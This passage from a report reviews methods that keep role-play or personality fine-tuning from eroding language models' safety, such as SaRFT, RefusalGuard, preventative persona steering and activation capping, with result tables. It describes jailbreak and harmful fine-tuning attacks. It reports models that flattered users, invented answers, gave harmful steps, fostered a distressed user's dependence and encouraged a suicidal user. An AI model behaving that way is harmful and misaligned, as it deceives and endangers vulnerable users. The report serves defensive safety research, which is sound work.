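L = −Σ_D Σₜ log p_new(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ_R KL( p_new(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x) )

D is the whole dataset and R is the risky part. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards imitation. The second keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the risky answers, where the two terms conflict. Zhao and colleagues set the balance between them, λ, separately for each character and model, so a developer with a new character would have to tune it again.

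The paper compares SaRFT with four general methods for preserving safety. SEAL ranks the training data and favours safe examples, SafeInstr adds safety examples, and SPPFT freezes the layers that matter most for safety. Vaccine is applied before fine-tuning and is meant to make the model's safety harder to weaken. The table gives averages over ten characters, with fine-tuning allowed to change all the weights.

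| Method | LLaMA-3, role-play score | LLaMA-3, harmful requests refused | LLaMA-3, jailbreaks refused | Qwen2.5, harmful requests refused | Gemma-2, harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.50 | 95.06% | 78.80% | 94.31% | 98.10% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.62 | 72.97% | 46.10% | 81.31% | 91.44% |
| SEAL | 26.91 | 73.83% | 31.84% | 81.49% | 90.97% |
| SafeInstr | 27.14 | 76.72% | 50.48% | 82.70% | 87.79% |
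| Vaccine | 26.76 | 74.49% | 34.72% | 72.43% | 71.64% |
| SPPFT | 27.09 | 78.13% | 49.50% | 82.26% | 90.29% |
| SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08% | 62.48% | 91.98% | 95.15% |

On LLaMA-3, SaRFT recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost refusals of plain requests and half of the lost resistance to jailbreaks, without making role-play worse. All four other methods left Gemma less safe than plain fine-tuning did. Vaccine also did so for Qwen, and both SEAL and Vaccine made LLaMA-3 easier to jailbreak. SafeInstr's safety examples helped two of the models slightly and hurt the third, so relying on such examples alone is risky.

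With LoRA, SaRFT's advantage is less clear. SEAL's refusal rates were slightly higher than SaRFT's on LLaMA-3 (93.76% against 93.55%) and Gemma (97.28% against 96.98%), but its models played their characters less well.

SaRFT may also weaken the model's character when it refuses a request. When a user asked the Stephen Hawking model how to make bullets, the SaRFT version declined in an ordinary assistant's voice. The SPPFT version also avoided helping, but stayed in character by saying that a physicist knew nothing about firearms. The SEAL and SafeInstr versions gave general steps.

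### Holding the first words in place

If refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, a developer can limit how much training changes the probabilities of those tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its token probabilities changed most at the start of its answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The researchers designed a training objective that limits changes to the opening tokens, and found that models trained with it kept more of their safety under such attacks.

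A simple version of the idea adds a KL penalty at each position t, with its own strength βₜ:

loss = −Σₜ log p_new(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + Σₜ βₜ KL( p_new(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_old(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The developer makes βₜ large for the first few tokens and close to zero after that. Suppose every training answer begins with "Arr", and the old model gives that word a probability of 0.1%. With no penalty, training pushes the probability towards 100%. With the penalty, the probability at the best solution to this formula is about 97% if β₁ is 0.1, but only 18% if β₁ is 1.

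That is awkward for personality training, because a character's voice often shows in its first words. A penalty strong enough to protect refusals might also remove the character's greeting. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmful requests, much as SaRFT applies its penalty only to risky answers.

Qi and colleagues also suggest training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made their model more robust to several common attacks. The same training might let a playful model open with a joke and still refuse.

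### Keeping updates away from refusals

Other methods identify the part of the model that matters to safety. Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) projects the fine-tuned weights of selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace", a limited set of directions associated with safety. It needs no extra data or training, but it requires the base version of the model and works only with LoRA. In Zhao and colleagues' role-play tests, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points over plain LoRA, compared with 10.0 to 11.3 for SaRFT.

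*RefusalGuard* describes a 2026 method that works on activations instead of weights:

1. Find a few directions in the original model's activations that control refusal, and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying along them.
2. Freeze the model's weights and add small trainable modules that edit its activations, changing h to h̃.
3. Train those modules on the new data, with a penalty for edits along the refusal directions:

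loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

If an edit moves an activation by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 at right angles to it, the penalty is 3² = 9. The movement at right angles is not penalized, so the model can use it to learn the new task.

The researchers tested the method by training models on ten harmful examples. The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B results for this method and two others that reshape activations.

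| Method | Attack success rate on AdvBench | Answers with a top or near-top harm score | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 21% | 67.0% |

The first two columns are hard to reconcile. If fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, 21% of the answers should not have received one of the highest harm scores. RefusalGuard has the best results on both measures, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

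The penalty probably accounts for much of the benefit, because editing activations without it quickly weakened refusals. But the method also lowered scores on maths and two other tests of ability, and the researchers did not try it on personality data. The method would protect a warm model's refusals only if warmth can develop mostly outside the refusal directions.

### Gentler training, averaging and repair

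Since large updates do more damage, a developer can look for a solution that small changes in the weights do not easily upset. Sharpness-aware training does this in two steps:

w′ = w + ρ ∇L(w) ÷ ‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η ∇L(w′)

The first step moves the weights w a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights, with learning rate η. Each update needs two gradients instead of one. Guo and colleagues tested a variant called ASAM, which adjusts the first step to the size of the weights. Like LoRA, it reduced the early drop in refusals but protected the model less as the training data grew.

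Weight averaging works after training. The developer mixes the old and new weights:

final = old + α (new − old)

Setting α to 1 gives the retuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. For LoRA, this only requires multiplying the added matrices by α. The drift measurements by Wang, Zhang and colleagues give some reason to expect a lower α to help, since safety dropped sharply only after about six units of movement in the danger direction. A model that had moved eight units would return to four with α at 0.5. Its personality would probably fade as well, but a developer can try several values of α without retraining.

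Merging uses the same arithmetic with more than one fine-tuned copy. A developer could train one copy for humour and another for safety, then add both changes to the original weights. The two changes may interfere with each other, so the merged model needs the same tests as any other retuned version.

A developer can also repair refusals with a short round of safety training. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with only 10 to 50 safety examples, which makes this one of the easiest remedies. For a model with a personality, it would make sense to write those examples in the new voice and check for over-refusal afterwards.

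### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to find one. A developer prompts a model to answer questions while showing the trait, then while showing its opposite, and uses a second model to discard answers that miss the mark. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

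v = (mean activation on answers with the trait) − (mean activation on answers with the opposite trait)

This does not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes cases where the model refuses to write the examples, or where the two sets of examples produce no usable difference.

A developer can subtract the vector while people are using the model, to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also describes a preventative use, in which the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

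h̃ = h + εv

A simplified example shows why adding flattery during training can prevent it. Suppose the training answers have a flattery level of 3 and the model starts at 0. In ordinary training, the weights learn to supply all 3. If the vector already supplies 3, the weights have nothing to learn, and the model returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 5, the weights have to learn −2 to match the data.

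Grant and colleagues checked this by measuring how each training example pushed the activations. "Evil" training data pushed them further in the evil direction without the vector, but in the opposite direction with it. When the researchers cancelled this part of the training signal, the defence weakened but did not disappear, so the reversal explains only some of the protection.

Wang, Zou and Wu used a similar technique in their sycophancy experiments, with a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many simpler features. Adding the sycophancy direction during training left the models less sycophantic, and adding modest amounts of the opposite direction left them more sycophantic, as the explanation predicts. At high strengths, though, random directions reduced sycophancy in the largest model at least as much as the chosen one did, so a drop in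 the trait does not prove that the direction worked for the intended reason.

Preventative steering can also help a model that has already learned a bad trait. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already strongly "evil" and trained it on more of the same data. On a 100-point scale, its evil score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without it. Inoculation prompting, using three prompts in rotation, lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

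### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering can suppress harmless traits that a developer wants the model to learn. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Grant and colleagues wrote all their "evil" training answers in capitals, so that the model could learn a harmless style along with the harmful trait. Preventative steering cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also cut the share of capitals among the model's letters from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the evil trait but also blocked the capitals. A developer who used a sycophancy vector to keep a warm model from becoming sycophantic might likewise lose some of the warmth.

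Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured how much preventative steering impairs learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 new facts, which made it more likely to invent answers. They then used steering to bring the rate of invented answers back to its original level.

| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| None | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93% |
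| Fine-tuning, vector subtracted during use | 37% |
| Fine-tuning, vector added during training | 79% |

Preventative steering preserved much more of the new knowledge than subtracting the vector later did, and MMLU scores barely changed. Steering also did little harm to general knowledge when the training data was clean. Chen and Arditi did not test refusals.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic answers and added the sycophancy vector at different strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering. HarmBench and XSTest both contain harmful requests, and lower scores on both indicate safer behavior.

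| Model | Sycophancy score with strongest steering | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Unsafe answers on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | slightly higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Without steering, trait scores after training were between 89% and 100%. Compared with those scores, the vector removed much of the sycophancy in Llama but little in the largest Qwen model. The two safety tests gave different results, and a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed the 17-point rise in unsafe answers from that model.

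A vector for hallucination, or making things up, had a much larger effect on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the hallucination score was still 77.3%. Tang and colleagues think training on invented facts had weakened refusals and that the vector mostly counteracted this. They did not report how often the steered model refused harmless requests, so it may have refused more of everything.

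Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. That may be why the traits were harder to suppress. Either way, a developer cannot tell from a stable knowledge score whether refusals have changed.

### Keeping a model near its assistant persona

A related method is meant to keep a model in its usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models as they played up to 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default assistant. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the characters.

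Conversations about coding and practical tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional confessions and questions about the models' own experience moved them away from it, and harmful answers were more common farther from that end. This matters for companion apps, where such conversations are normal.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

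Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. The researchers applied this to 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. The change cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings by comparing results on these same measures, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

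Activation capping is unusual among these methods because its developers also looked at distressed users. Without capping, Qwen promised to be with a simulated user forever as the user withdrew from other people, and Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. With capping, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's distress. These are only a few selected conversations. The researchers also replayed the same user messages each time, whereas a real user would have responded to the better replies.

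Capping probably suits some personalities better than others. For Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant included "supportive" and "patient", while "sarcastic" and "irreverent" were among the furthest. A cap that makes a sarcastic assistant much less sarcastic might therefore leave a warm one's manner mostly unchanged. The limits also need checking for each use. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set in English do not transfer to other languages, and personality training might also shift the model's normal position.

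### Leaving the weights alone

The surest way to avoid damage from fine-tuning is to set the personality with a system prompt instead. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and a developer can withdraw it in minutes if something goes wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with 95 characters, though, prompting improved role-play only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. Newer and larger models may follow such prompts better than the 8-billion-parameter model tested.

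Prompts can still weaken safety. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles in a system prompt, then asked it harmful questions. The further the role took the model from its default assistant persona, the more often it tended to answer harmfully. The character also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts asking for warmth also made some of their models less accurate.

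Another method, ROSE, changes how the model chooses its words. It compares the probability of each possible next word under the normal prompt and under a prompt that asks for unsafe behaviour, then avoids words that the second prompt makes more likely. When Zhao and colleagues added ROSE to their fine-tuned LLaMA-3 models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 72.97% to 94.48%, a higher rate than with SaRFT. But the role-play score fell from 26.62 to 23.67, so the models lost more than half of what they had gained from fine-tuning.

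Developers can also put filters around the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Retuning the chat model doesn't change these filters, but it can make harmful replies harder to detect. One of Eiras and colleagues' graders missed 12% of harmful answers in their original form and 36% in story form. Suppose a storytelling model answers 10% of harmful requests. An output filter with that grader's error rates would let through answers to 3.6% of the harmful requests, instead of 1.2% if the answers weren't written as stories.

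### Honesty, distress and further fine-tuning

Most of these methods protect refusals, which are only one of the three properties that personality training can harm.

| Method | Evidence on honesty | Evidence on distress and dependence | If someone fine-tunes the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaRFT | None | None | Needs the penalty again |
| RefusalGuard | None | None | Needs the penalty again |
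| Brief safety training | None | None | Ordinary data can undo it |
| Preventative steering | Reduces sycophancy and invented answers | None | Needs the vector again |
| Activation capping | One conversation about a delusion | A few conversations | May need new limits |
| System prompt | Warmth prompts can reduce accuracy | Little | The prompt stays, but the model may respond to it differently |
| Input and output filters | Poorly suited to it | Can catch explicit danger signs | Filters stay the same |

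Filters are a poor defence against dishonesty because a false answer can look as harmless as a true one. To catch it, the filter would need to be more accurate about the facts than the chat model. A filter that checks one message at a time would also miss emotional reliance. "I'm always here for you" is acceptable once, but may be harmful as the hundredth such message to someone who has stopped seeing friends.

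A developer could use a penalty like SaRFT's to protect more than refusals. For example, the developer could collect conversations with mistaken or distressed users and penalise the new model for moving away from the old model's replies. This would help only where the old model responded well. If it already flattered users, the penalty would preserve the flattery.

Preventative steering comes closest to protecting honesty directly, but it does not reliably protect refusals, which dropped in Wang, Zou and Wu's smallest model. To protect both, a developer would have to combine it with another measure, such as safety examples in the training data.

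Few of these defences last if another company fine-tunes the model without them. Guo and colleagues gave models extra safety training until almost no attacks succeeded, then trained them on 100 ordinary examples. Up to 85.7% of attacks then succeeded. Vaccine was meant to prepare a model for this situation, yet it produced the lowest refusal rates for both Qwen and Gemma in the full fine-tuning comparison. A company that releases a model's weights can't count on the model's refusals surviving a customer's changes. If the company runs the customised model on its own servers, it can at least keep its filters in place and test each new version before people use it.
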